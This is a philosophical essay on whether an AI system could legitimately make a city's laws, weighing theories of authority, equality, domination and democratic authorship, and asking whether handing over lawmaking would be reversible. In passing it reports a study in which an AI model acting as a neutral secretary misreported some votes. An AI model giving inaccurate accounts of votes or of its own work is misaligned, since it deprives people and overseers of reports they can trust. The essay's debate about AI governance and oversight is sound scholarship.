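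An opaque system could meet the second condition for its forecasts. Patients rely on drugs that have done well in trials without knowing how the drugs work, and ten years of accurate forecasts would give drivers similar evidence. But drivers would have no such evidence about how the system weighs people's interests, because no instrument can measure whether a price was fair to low-paid drivers.

*Authority and Expertise* raises a related difficulty. It argues that an expert's authority makes up for people's unreliability, so that authority is justified only if obeying the expert doesn't expose them to very similar problems. A driver who misjudges traffic because she can't follow the data may be just as bad at noticing that the vendor has changed the weights.

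Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account cannot explain why a democratic decision might give people a moral reason to comply apart from its results. A supporter of the algocrat could reply that democratic decisions give no such reason. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. This objection is harder to dismiss. If your neighbour were a brilliant nutritionist and you would eat better by obeying her, you might be foolish to ignore her, but you wouldn't owe her obedience, and she would have no right to fine you for disobeying. Similarly, the system's record shows that drivers would be wise to take its advice, but not that it has the right to charge them.

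### Brennan's right to competent government

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) starts with the people who hold power now. He imagines a jury that convicts a defendant without paying attention to the trial, and argues that enforcing the verdict would be unjust even if it happened to be correct. He draws a general "competence principle" from such cases. It is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or seriously alter their prospects, if either the decision to do so or the body making it is incompetent or morally unreasonable.

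Citizens cannot opt out of the result of an election, so Brennan applies the principle to voters too. He proposes a moderate epistocracy, a system in which political power legally requires knowledge. One version would let only people who pass an exam vote. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the exam would be unjust too, because reasonable people could object to wherever the line is drawn. He considers this a smaller injustice, comparable to a voting age that excludes some capable seventeen-year-olds. He admits that nobody knows whether exams would improve policy, since the party in power might rig them. He suggests a trial in a state such as New Hampshire.

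Brennan argues only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. So even if ignorant voters have no right to impose their choices, it doesn't follow that a highly competent machine does. If councillors know too little to set the charge, the city has a reason to take the decision away from them, but it still has to find someone with a right to make it. It could also brief the councillors better.

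A further difficulty is that Brennan applies his principle to each decision. A jury that handled every earlier case carefully cannot use its record to defend one careless verdict. By the same reasoning, the system's ten-year record would not justify a charge based on a broken sensor, so somebody competent would still have to check each decision.

The competence principle also counts against the council, because the care worker excluded by its definition of "resident" can fairly say that nobody made that decision competently. Brennan's argument therefore gives the city a strong reason to consult the system before it votes, but a much weaker one to stop voting.

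### Estlund's reply

David Estlund, the best-known critic of epistocracy, agrees in *Democratic Authority* (2007) that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones. But he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent, not from her expertise, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

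David Estlund requires that any justification of political power be acceptable to all qualified points of view. A view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, he writes, it would not follow that others may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. But some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, do not qualify, because otherwise a racist could veto every government.

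Estlund does not think fairness alone justifies democracy. A coin toss is also fair, since everyone has the same lack of influence over the result, and it costs much less than an election. We want a vote because we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks the jury got it wrong still may not free the prisoner, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the guilty. Mistaken democratic laws can likewise bind people. On this view, democracy has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all qualified points of view could accept, so a more accurate procedure may still have no right to rule if some of them could not accept it.

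In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He adds that defending democracy by general acceptability is close to circular. His first point does not apply to Estlund, whose case does not rest on numbers. The charge of circularity is more serious, because Estlund leaves open which views qualify, and someone could choose them so that democracy wins. Brennan suggests that his own complaint about incompetent voters might be a qualifying objection to democracy.

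A reasonable resident might suspect that the city's system has a bias its record doesn't reveal. Estlund raises this worry about giving educated people extra votes, and it is plainly reasonable about AI today, though it might not always be. Brennan points out that nobody could reasonably object to a voter exam if there were indisputable evidence that it worked, and the same could become true of an AI system's forecasts. But the resident could accept every forecast and still think that the system gives too little weight to plumbers who need their vans. More evidence about traffic would not make that view unreasonable.

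The plumber could complain about the council's priorities too, but the majority on the council can answer that he had the same vote as everyone else, that voting does better than chance, and that another vote can reverse the result. It does not have to claim to be wiser than he is, which is the only justification the system would have if it governed without a vote.

Estlund's defence might not hold against every future machine, because he only conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement could be shown, to the satisfaction of all qualified points of view, to serve justice better. He also holds that people can fall under an authority they never accepted if refusing it would have been wrong, as it would be wrong to refuse a decent system of criminal courts. A supporter of the algocrat could argue that it would also be wrong to refuse a system that would prevent famines. The dispute would then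 be over whether anyone could reasonably doubt that the system would prevent them, and whether it would have to rule to do so.

### A thousand voters and a thousand copies

Voters as a group may know more than any of them does alone, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows how. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently. The probability that the majority is right is

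$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right. Small differences in *p* have large effects as the group grows:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 84% | over 99.9% |

If the 1,001 voters were instead copies of one AI model that is right 55 per cent of the time, and the copies shared all their errors, they would all give the same answer. The majority would then be right 55 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy. If the copies shared their errors on half of the questions and made independent ones on the other half, the majority could be right at most 77.5 per cent of the time, however many copies voted. Running a model repeatedly can remove random errors, but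 not a mistake it makes consistently.

AI advice could also make the electorate less reliable even as it improves each voter's judgement. Suppose the 1,001 independent voters, each right 55 per cent of the time, all start following one chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority would then be wrong one time in ten, up from less than one time in a thousand. *Jury Theorems*, a working paper by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), describes this kind of tension between competence and independence as fundamental.

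The theorem is still a weak argument against AI government, because real voters are not independent either. They read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, sees "fatal obstacles" to applying the theorem to democracy. Political choices often have more than two options, and people with a shared prejudice can do worse than a coin toss, as the row for 45 per cent shows. Estlund overstates the theorem's strength in *Democratic Authority*, where he describes 1,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time as almost certain to reach the right answer, although their chance is about three in four.

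Dietrich and Spiekermann also point out, in a handbook chapter, that these theorems assume one alternative is objectively correct. That assumption is safe when the question is whether €9 would cut traffic by more than a fifth, but much less safe when the question is whether the city should charge €9.

### How good are the models?

Resting the case against AI lawmaking on incompetence would be unwise. AI agents already contribute to research in mathematics and physics, and Ricaud and Galushko wrote their 2026 paper to see whether that ability extends to law. Their simulated assemblies agreed on a core of sensible provisions, including due process. The drafting was weaker on who would carry those provisions out. Of 86 clauses on terminating an AI agent, only 18 specified who could do it. In another count, 27 clauses required due process or something similar without naming anyone to provide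 it.

One character always spoke first in the debates because its file name came first alphabetically. It supplied 36 per cent of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with about 15 per cent for most of the other characters. The model playing the neutral secretary also misreported some votes.

Programmers could fix the speaking order in minutes, and better models may well name the missing judges. Ricaud and Galushko acknowledge that the debate format may have left little room for such details. They found a more lasting weakness in how the models handled unfamiliar problems. Several clauses required an agent's consent before someone rewrote its values, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the resulting agent. The models had extended a human doctrine without accounting for the fact that one of its assumptions no longer held. This weakness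 would matter more for laws about new technology than for congestion charges, which have many human precedents.

A developer can correct a wrong forecast by comparing it with what happened, but has nothing similar to check a political leaning against. Ricaud and Galushko cite recent studies that found political bias in language models, and Engel found that models given moral dilemmas differ over when to sacrifice one person for several. A model that recommended €6 half of the time and €9 the other half would be inconsistent, not neutral. The developer could train it to agree with the average voter, existing law or a panel of philosophers, but each of these is a political choice.

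Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that sufficiently robust expertise is often unavailable on complex political issues. AI may well provide that expertise on a law's effects, but it is much harder to see what would establish expertise about how much weight to give a plumber's inconvenience.

### How far can prediction replace choice?

Many political arguments are partly about facts, so prediction can help settle them. Suppose the system predicts that moving two bus lanes would reduce delay, pollution and hardship at no extra cost. Councillors who care about those three things would no longer have to weigh them against one another. They would still have to judge whether anything else matters, such as a war memorial that one of the lanes might run past.

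When the options involve a trade-off, the system could try to learn the council's priorities from its past votes. By choosing €6 over €9, the council implied that removing seven points of traffic was not worth taking €60 a month from low-paid drivers. The system could predict that the council would also reject a parking fee that hurt the same drivers as much and removed only three points of traffic. This would usefully alert councillors who were about to contradict themselves. But they may now regret the earlier vote, and even a correct prediction that they will repeat it gives them no reason to do so.

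The system could instead infer what residents want from their purchases, travel and online activity. Lechterman discusses this approach as "data democracy" and objects that such data may record impulses people wish they didn't have. Someone would have to decide which purchases reflect a person's values and which reflect those impulses.

A more ambitious system would predict what residents would choose if they were well informed. For example, it might predict that 60 per cent would support a €9 charge after spending a week with doctors who treat asthma, but 45 per cent would after a week with low-paid drivers. Even if both predictions were accurate, the council would still have to choose which one to use, or how to combine them, and that choice would decide whether the charge was adopted.

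If there is a true answer about how much hardship cleaner air is worth, a sufficiently capable AI system might in theory find it, and legislative judgement would become another kind of prediction. Estlund allows that there may be moral truths and that some people may know them better than others. But he argues that even if such a system existed, reasonable residents would have no agreed way to recognise its answers as true.

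### Slater on lotteries and machines

Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that good results and agreement with the public may still not be enough. He starts with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to replace elected parliaments with about 300 randomly chosen citizens for each area of policy. Members would serve for three years, with a third leaving every year. Guerrero thinks this "lottocracy" would respond better to the public and govern better, partly because there would be little return on bribing someone who has a small say for three years.

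Slater then imagines Landru, an AI lawmaker named after a computer in *Star Trek*. It uses surveys and social media to learn what people want, and its policies are so much better than the politicians' that voters eventually hold a referendum and hand everything over to it. If responsiveness and good government were all that mattered, Landru would beat both parliament and the lottery. Slater concludes that what he calls authorisation matters too. A society is autonomous only if its members make the important decisions about how it lives themselves, even if someone else would have made the same ones.

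Slater compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have chosen the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to decide such things, he would not have wronged her, but Slater thinks she might still feel that something was missing. The comparison is weaker for a council vote, because the residents who lost did not choose the outcome either. Slater therefore has to rely on the autonomy of the whole group, and he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether groups can have beliefs or intentions.

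Lechterman considers a similar idea, that people would feel alienated from a world they had no part in making. He is unsure how much this matters, since many people might accept some alienation in return for far less injustice. That seems right, as a family whose child has asthma may care more about clean air than about who set the charge. Lechterman also doubts that the ideal of equality can exclude the algocrat, because it would not live among citizens as a privileged person. Authorisation is probably best understood as a way for legislation to fail Raz's first extra condition. For some laws, as in choosing a spouse, deciding for ourselves matters more than deciding perfectly, but other laws are more like setting the timing of traffic lights.

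Slater would accept AI-written laws if the public authorised them regularly, rather than in a single referendum, and understood what it was authorising. He also argues that the public could not authorise a law from a "black box", so the system would have to give its reasons for choosing that law over the alternatives. This requirement goes too far if it covers the model's internal workings, which residents don't need to understand to judge a by-law.

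### What a handover would add

If the council can adopt the system's proposals by vote, it can get most of the benefits of the system's competence without giving up the decision. Suppose the system proposes 100 good by-laws and the council, after seeing the evidence, passes 90. Handing over legislative judgement would save time, but otherwise it would only add the remaining ten. The epistemic argument for a handover therefore rests on those ten by-laws, not all 100.

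The council may reject some of the ten because its members give more weight to hardship than the system does. It may reject others because car-park owners pay for election campaigns, and residents would then breathe dirtier air for a bad reason. Handing the decision to the system would end the car-park owners' influence, at least until they found a way to influence the vendor. (Slater mentions a similar objection to lottocracy, that rich interests could capture the experts who advise the randomly chosen citizens.) But it would also override councillors who had honestly weighed the evidence and disagreed.

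The council could instead publish each proposal it rejects, with the forecast and its reasons. Residents could then see what they had lost because of the rejection and vote accordingly. They won't always notice or care enough, and the city will sometimes keep a worse by-law than the one the system proposed.

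## What would be lost even if the AI's laws were good?

Suppose the city hands the decision over anyway. The pricing system makes traffic by-laws without a council vote, and for ten years they are good ones. The air is cleaner, low-paid drivers pay little and night-shift hospital staff pay nothing. One plumber still thinks the charge on his van is too high and complains that he had no say in it. It isn't obvious what he has lost, since a council might also have voted against what he wanted.

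Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, think a complaint like the plumber's can remain valid no matter how good the government is. They compare it to taking over the finances of a friend who spends impulsively, which you have no right to do however well you invest the money. Estlund made the same point against rule by experts. But the friend would lose control of their own money, while the plumber never had the right to set the charge alone. Philosophers disagree about what he loses instead.

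### If a machine rules, is anyone on top?

Niko Kolodny answers in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that people have a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) sets out this view and disputes it. For Kolodny, you can be someone's inferior because they have power over you, have more power than you over others, or enjoy higher regard for no good reason. Such differences are objectionable only when they are "untempered". A driving instructor's power to order you to brake is tempered because it applies only in the car and ends with the lesson, whereas the state's power covers most of life and almost nobody can escape it.

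Kolodny therefore needs further conditions to explain why citizens are not the inferiors of their officials. Impersonal reasons must justify the officials' power, and officials must use that power only to serve such reasons. They must live under the rules they make and answer to citizens for them. Citizens must also have equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power. If I have as much influence over a decision as anyone else, I cannot point to anyone as my superior.

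This reasoning does not seem to count against lawmaking by an AI. Every resident has the same influence over its by-laws, namely none, so the plumber cannot name anyone who has more. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can rank above or below one another, and calls it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. He traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, so that dislike may have no bearing on software.

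The council may even be less equal, because its sixty members plainly have more influence than the plumber. *The Pecking Order* defends representative democracy, but others doubt that equality supports it so firmly. *What Role Can Equality Play in the Justification of Representative Democracy?* (2018) argues that equality gives us reason to prefer representative democracy to oligarchy or monarchy, but that the wide discretion officials have between elections is a problem for equality. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, suggests that egalitarians should be open to other ways of reducing the hierarchy that political rule threatens to create. An AI legislator might be one way to do this.

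The obvious answer is that people are behind the machine. Kolodny says that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, similarly holds that a relation between a person and a bot has so far ultimately been a relation with the people who design or deploy the bot, though he adds that generative AI may change this. Whether the answer works depends on what those people can still do.

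The objection applies fully if the vendor's engineers can change the weights at any time. An engineer who can cut the plumber's bill by raising the weight on hardship has a power over him that he cannot escape and did not vote for. The same is true of an owner who can give that engineer orders, or an official who decides which traffic data the system receives. These people are his superiors even if they never change the settings.

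Suppose the engineers set the weights once, the council sealed the system, and nobody can open it again. The engineers held power for an afternoon and have paid the same charge as everyone else since. They resemble Jefferson's dead lawmakers, who bind the living but are hardly their social superiors. The objection from hierarchy is therefore weakest when the system is hardest to change, which is awkward for anyone who wants to rest the whole case for democracy on Kolodny's kind of equality.

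No real system would stay sealed for long. It would need repairs, new data and security updates, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a repair. But the engineers might not know what their changes would do. Danaher points out in *The Threat of Algocracy* that such systems can outgrow their builders' understanding. Someone who can change every resident's charge without being able to predict the result has less power than a dictator, but far more than the plumber.

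In *Replies*, Kolodny describes two natural remedies for inequalities that arise from shared "material and symbolic frameworks". People could have equal influence over the framework, or they could change it so that it gives nobody greater power than anyone else. In the city, residents could vote on the system's weights, or they could seal it. Either might satisfy a person who cared only about rank, even though voting would keep a good deal of democracy and sealing the system would end it.

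### An equality that everyone can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano defends voting by arguing that a just society must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what is good for them and tend to favour their own interests without noticing, so no set of laws will look equally good for everyone. But each person can see that everyone has one vote. If somebody rules without regard to other people's votes, those people have reason to think that their judgement counts for less.

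The plumber cannot tell whether the system gave his van the right weight, because reasonable people disagree about what that weight should be. But he can see that nobody else had a vote either. Why is this equality any less public than the equality of everyone having a vote?

Christiano can answer that people have interests in taking part. They need to correct what others wrongly assume about them, to live in a society that makes some sense to them, and to have others recognise them as people whose judgement matters. Equality that serves these interests for everyone is better than equality that serves them for nobody. This is a good answer, but it no longer rests on equality alone. It also depends on how much having a say is worth to people, and a parent whose child has asthma might trade some of that say for cleaner air.

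### The benevolent master

Pettit's objection applies to the AI more directly, because he is concerned with power rather than rank. For Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere more or less at will in the other's important choices, even if it never does. Interference can mean removing an option, penalising it or misrepresenting it. An employer who could fire you for your political opinions dominates you even if he lets you say whatever you like, because you speak with his permission.

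Good laws therefore do not answer this objection. Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. He argues that enough goodwill from Torvald could solve the problem of Nora's lower rank but not the problem of domination, because Torvald would still have power over her. An AI system that always made good by-laws for a city would have similar power over everyone who lived there.

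It is unclear whether software can dominate anyone. Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal in changing circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He distinguishes groups that make their own plans, such as a local council, from teams that only follow ready-made ones, such as lifeguards. An AI system that works out which by-law would serve the city best seems to be a planner in this sense. But Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, and people disagree about whether AI is aware of anything. If representing what it can change is enough, the system dominates the residents. If it isn't, a sealed system would be more like bad weather, which restricts people without dominating them, though the comparison seems odd for a system that issues fines.

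A supporter of AI can reply that republicans, as philosophers of this school call themselves, should welcome automation. A traffic warden may pick on a driver he dislikes, while software can apply the same rule to everyone. Pettit holds that a state must not have the power to discriminate between individuals. This is a strong argument for using software to apply rules, but a weaker one for using it to make them, because Pettit also objects to a state that is free to choose whatever uniform laws it likes. He thinks citizens can limit this discretion by choosing who governs and by contesting decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

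Pettit calls his test of whether citizens have enough control "tough luck." If the government builds a prison behind your house, you should have good reason to think that you were unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on officials who were hostile or indifferent to you. The best defense of an AI lawmaker is that it is not hostile to anyone, so you would have better grounds than ever for blaming bad luck. But Pettit applies the test to a system of control that citizens share equally. Without such control, the AI's lack of hostility is itself a matter of luck, and the next update could change it.

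The plumber could take his complaint to the AI system, which would probably answer within seconds and in more detail than any councillor. But if the system alone decides whether his objection succeeds, he depends on its discretion, as Nora depends on Torvald's. To contest the by-law in Pettit's sense, he needs a court, a council or an electorate that can overrule the system.

### Settling it together

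Jeremy Waldron is concerned with what a community does when it legislates. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999) he describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. He considers it an achievement when hundreds of representatives with different religions, interests and ideas of justice settle on one text. Majority voting respects them because it counts each view equally and doesn't require anyone to pretend the disagreement has gone away.

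The AI's €9 charge may be better than anything the council would have passed, but the plumber and the nurse have not settled their dispute about it. They are like tenants whose landlord fixes a leaking roof without asking them. In the next building, neighbours who share a leaking roof argue for a month, vote, and pay for slates that some of them think are ugly. The landlord's slates are better and both roofs keep the rain out, but only the neighbours have dealt with their problem themselves.

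People can also act together by appointing someone to decide for them. Two sisters who cannot agree on how to divide their mother's furniture may ask an uncle to do it, and a city could likewise choose an AI system as its arbitrator. The vote to appoint it would be a joint act in Waldron's sense. But the uncle settles only one dispute. If the system makes every later by-law, residents have acted together only once, when they appointed it. That may be enough for the timing of traffic lights, but it seems far too little for abortion or taxation, where people want to know what their fellow citizens are willing to accept.

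### Authors of the law

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Jürgen Habermas makes the more demanding claim that a law is legitimate only if the people who must obey it can also see themselves as its authors. They can do so if the law comes from an open, legally organised process of discussion in which citizens could agree to it. For Habermas, it would not be enough for a machine to simulate that discussion and enact whatever it predicts everyone would accept, because real people have to give the reasons and hear the answers.

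Habermas gives the example of laws meant to protect women at work. Special rules for pregnancy and motherhood made some employers more willing to dismiss women, and the rules rested on conventional ideas of what women needed. He concludes that the people affected must help decide which differences between them and others should matter in law. So he would question whether we can grant that the AI's laws are good before the people who live under them have argued about them.

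An AI system could interview every working woman in a country within a day, and so might avoid the mistakes in Habermas's example. But the women would only be sources of information, and the system would decide what followed from their answers. Separate interviews, like AI proxies, would also miss how the women might change one another's minds.

Habermas calls citizens the authors of their laws in the sense that their debates can reach parliament and reopen any law. Most people can be authors in this sense without ever having influenced a statute. On this view, citizens could in time become the authors of a law that a machine drafted, provided they can still change it, but not of a law that nobody can reopen, even if that law is much better.

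### The threat of algocracy

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do within it. People may have to approve each action, may only be able to override the system, or may have no part at all. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He accepts that good results also count towards legitimacy, so he sees a trade-off rather than a reason to ban the technology.

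He illustrates the threat with Amazon's warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and lamps with lamps. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which saves space, but workers can no longer find anything without its directions. The same could happen to law. An AI system might replace the congestion by-law with 4,000 categories of journey, each with its own price and sensible by itself. The result might be fairer than a flat €6, but no councillor could predict how changing one category would affect the rest.

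Danaher thinks people don't need to understand every detail of a system, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead to a result. A general description, such as "it charges those who cause the most congestion", is too little. He considers several ways to keep people involved. Human reviewers would probably be a small group of experts, which would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts, and it is hard to introduce review once an opaque system has taken over. He also discusses drugs or implants that improve people's reasoning, and cameras that let citizens watch officials, but neither would make a complex system understandable.

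Danaher's last suggestion, that everyone should have an AI partner, has become the most realistic. The plumber can ask a chatbot what the 4,000 categories mean for his van. Danaher was doubtful because human-computer chess teams at the time played best when the human did not second-guess the machine too much. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. An assistant can help the plumber understand the by-law, but if he simply accepts its advice, he isn't taking part in any decision.

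Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate because it leads to rulers breaching their duties to the public and violating the public's rights, not because it is wrong in itself. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that critics need a different argument against algorithms. This is a fair criticism of the idea that an algorithm can wrong people by being hard to understand, but it doesn't excuse the councillors who installed one, since they have a duty to explain how they govern.

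A simpler reply, which Pamuk's proposal suggested, is that residents can judge a by-law without understanding the model that wrote it. If the by-laws are short and the council publishes the evidence for them, they meet much of Danaher's demand for understanding, but not his demand for participation.

### New hands on an old power

Stone and Mittelstadt explain how a city could lose legitimacy without anyone seizing power. Legitimacy is a relation between particular people, those who decide and those who must live with the decision. If automation brings in a new party, or substantially changes what the old one can do, it creates a new relation that somebody has to justify. Stone and Mittelstadt do not claim that automation always does this. An insurer that already has a lawful right to set premiums may not need a new right just because it starts using software.

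The city's voters gave the council the right to set the charge. If the council lets a vendor's system set it, the vendor's engineers make policy choices that no voter authorised. The council's right doesn't automatically pass to them. The plumber used to owe €6 because the proper body had decided on it, and he can now ask why the engineers' choices should bind him.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees, arguing that AI creates no new need for justification when officials use it within institutions that are already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the amount of coercion is irrelevant because AI changes who holds the power or what kind of power it is. But it is hard for them to say how much change is enough to require a new justification. A council does not create a new ruler by replacing a paper map with a spreadsheet. It may do so if it hires a human consultant and adopts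 whatever she recommends, though few people would call the resulting by-laws illegitimate.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three ways to justify the new power. The first is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary, but a plumber who must drive into the centre cannot refuse. Poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so their consent does the least to justify the power. The second is to rely on reasons that no reasonable person could reject. Such reasons may settle basic rights, but reasonable people will still differ over how much hardship cleaner air is worth. They favour the third, democratic authorisation. Legislatures and regulators would set limits, and experts would make the technical choices within them. The closer citizens come to equal influence over those limits, the more legitimate the result.

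### Drafting, deciding, and the courts we already have

Some of these objections would also count against institutions that most people accept, which is a problem for anyone who raises them only against AI.

| Objection | AI drafts and the council votes | AI decides | Courts and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolodny on hierarchy | Applies if the vendor can steer the drafts | Applies if people can steer the system | Applies unless officials answer to citizens |
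| Christiano on public equality | Hardly applies | Applies | Applies in part, since few people choose judges or regulators |
| Pettit on domination | Hardly applies if the council can really refuse | Applies, however good the laws | Applies where nobody can contest or overrule them |
| Waldron on acting together | Applies if nobody debates the text | Applies | Applies to courts that strike down statutes |
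| Habermas on authorship | Applies if nobody debates the text | Applies unless citizens can reopen the laws | Applies to agencies that settle disputes about values |
| Danaher on algocracy | Applies if members cannot follow the text | Applies | Applies in part to any body of experts |
| Stone and Mittelstadt on new power | Applies if the vendor's choices shape policy | Applies without fresh authorisation | Applies when they pass decisions to a vendor |

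Waldron is a leading critic of letting judges overturn statutes in countries with a working legislature, so he can oppose an AI legislator without contradicting himself. People who admire constitutional courts need a different reason to oppose one. They can point out that a court waits for someone to bring a case, hears both sides and usually strikes a law down without writing its replacement. Elected politicians often choose the judges, and voters can sometimes amend the constitution in response to a ruling. An AI system under similar limits would deserve similar tolerance, but it would have much less power than a legislator.

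Using AI to draft laws loses fairly little. Waldron's view partly supports this, because he doubts that a large assembly has any single intention behind a statute. Its members have in common the text they voted on. If so, it matters little that the first version came from a machine without intentions, as long as the members argued about the words. The city's original by-law did not fully meet that condition, because the members argued about the price and never noticed the definition of "resident".

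### May a majority vote to hand over lawmaking?

Now suppose the residents hold a referendum after a fair campaign, and 60 per cent vote to let the AI system make the by-laws. Most of the objections above concern power that people did not grant, and here they have granted it.

If the residents can take the power back by an ordinary vote, delegating it to the system is much like creating an agency. This arrangement meets Kolodny's demand for equal influence at the level of the framework, and the system governs only as long as the voters allow it. The 40 per cent who lost can campaign to reverse the result. Waldron would still regret that residents no longer settle particular disputes together, but communities may reasonably decide which disputes are worth their time.

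The right to take back lawmaking power from the system must let the council overrule a single by-law and leave the rest in force. If the system has made 100 by-laws and most residents object to five, a choice between keeping the system and dismissing it doesn't let them reject only those five. They would probably keep all 100.

An irrevocable transfer is different, and John Stuart Mill's argument about slavery helps to explain why. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. We normally respect people's voluntary choices out of regard for their liberty. But a man who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, so enforcing the contract would defeat the purpose of respecting his choice. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free".

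By the same reasoning, respect for majority decisions cannot require us to enforce a decision to end majority rule. The case against the transfer is in one way stronger than the case against the contract, because Mill's slave sells only himself, whereas the 60 per cent would also sign away the votes of the 40 per cent and of everyone born later. A unanimous vote would not solve this, because people born later would still have had no say.

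The comparison with slavery is limited because a slave loses control over nearly everything, while residents under an AI legislator could still choose their jobs, friends and religion. An irrevocable transfer of power over parking rules alone would not be slavery. Mill's argument becomes stronger as the transfer covers more of the law, and is strongest if it includes the laws on speech, elections and property, on which the other freedoms depend. The argument does not rule out constitutional protection for the vote, because that protection preserves later majorities' ability to choose, which a permanent handover would take away.

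The hardest case is a transfer of power that residents can still reverse by law but no longer in practice. Suppose the city has 20 people who know how to design and run a traffic charge, loses 15 per cent of them each year, and replaces nobody because the software does the work. About ten would be left after one four-year term, five after two terms, and three after three terms. If training a new team takes three years, a majority elected to take the power back would spend most of its term preparing to do so.

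In Pettit's terms, it may be possible *that* the residents will regain the ability to govern themselves, but it isn't now possible *for* them to do so. He argues similarly about domination against the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who thought that a people who sustain a despot with their taxes and obedience could simply stop. Pettit replies that they cannot stop together without a plan that lets each person expect the others to stop too. The city could be in that position even if everyone wanted the council back, with staff waiting for instructions, councillors waiting for a working alternative, and drivers unsure which charge to pay.

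People may also stop asking whether AI lawmaking is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt cite research on embeddedness, which finds that the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider its legitimacy. That makes twelve years of silence even weaker evidence of the tacit consent that Madison relied on.

A supporter of the handover can fairly reply that nobody needs the old skills. If residents turn against one AI system, they can switch to another, which could take over the calculations much sooner than a new team of people. A city that buys its electricity is still free even if nobody at the town hall can build a power station. This reply is right about forecasting and drafting, provided that a rival system exists and the city owns its data.

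It does not cover the ability to judge. To replace one system with another, residents have to know what they want the new one to do differently, and somebody has to argue for it, win a majority and defend the result. Mill worried about losing this ability in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he attacked the common belief that a good despot would be the best ruler if one could be guaranteed. He imagined a man of superhuman ability managing all the affairs of a passive people, and asked what sort of human beings they would become. Mill added that the despot would have to suppress people's opinions, govern against constant opposition, or always give way to the public, in which case he would no longer be a despot.

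Mill may have exaggerated, since people can also learn to argue and compromise in families, unions and sports clubs. But people who have never had to choose between a nurse's asthmatic child and a plumber's livelihood, and then face both the nurse and the plumber, would be poorly prepared to start making such choices when the AI eventually made a law they hated.
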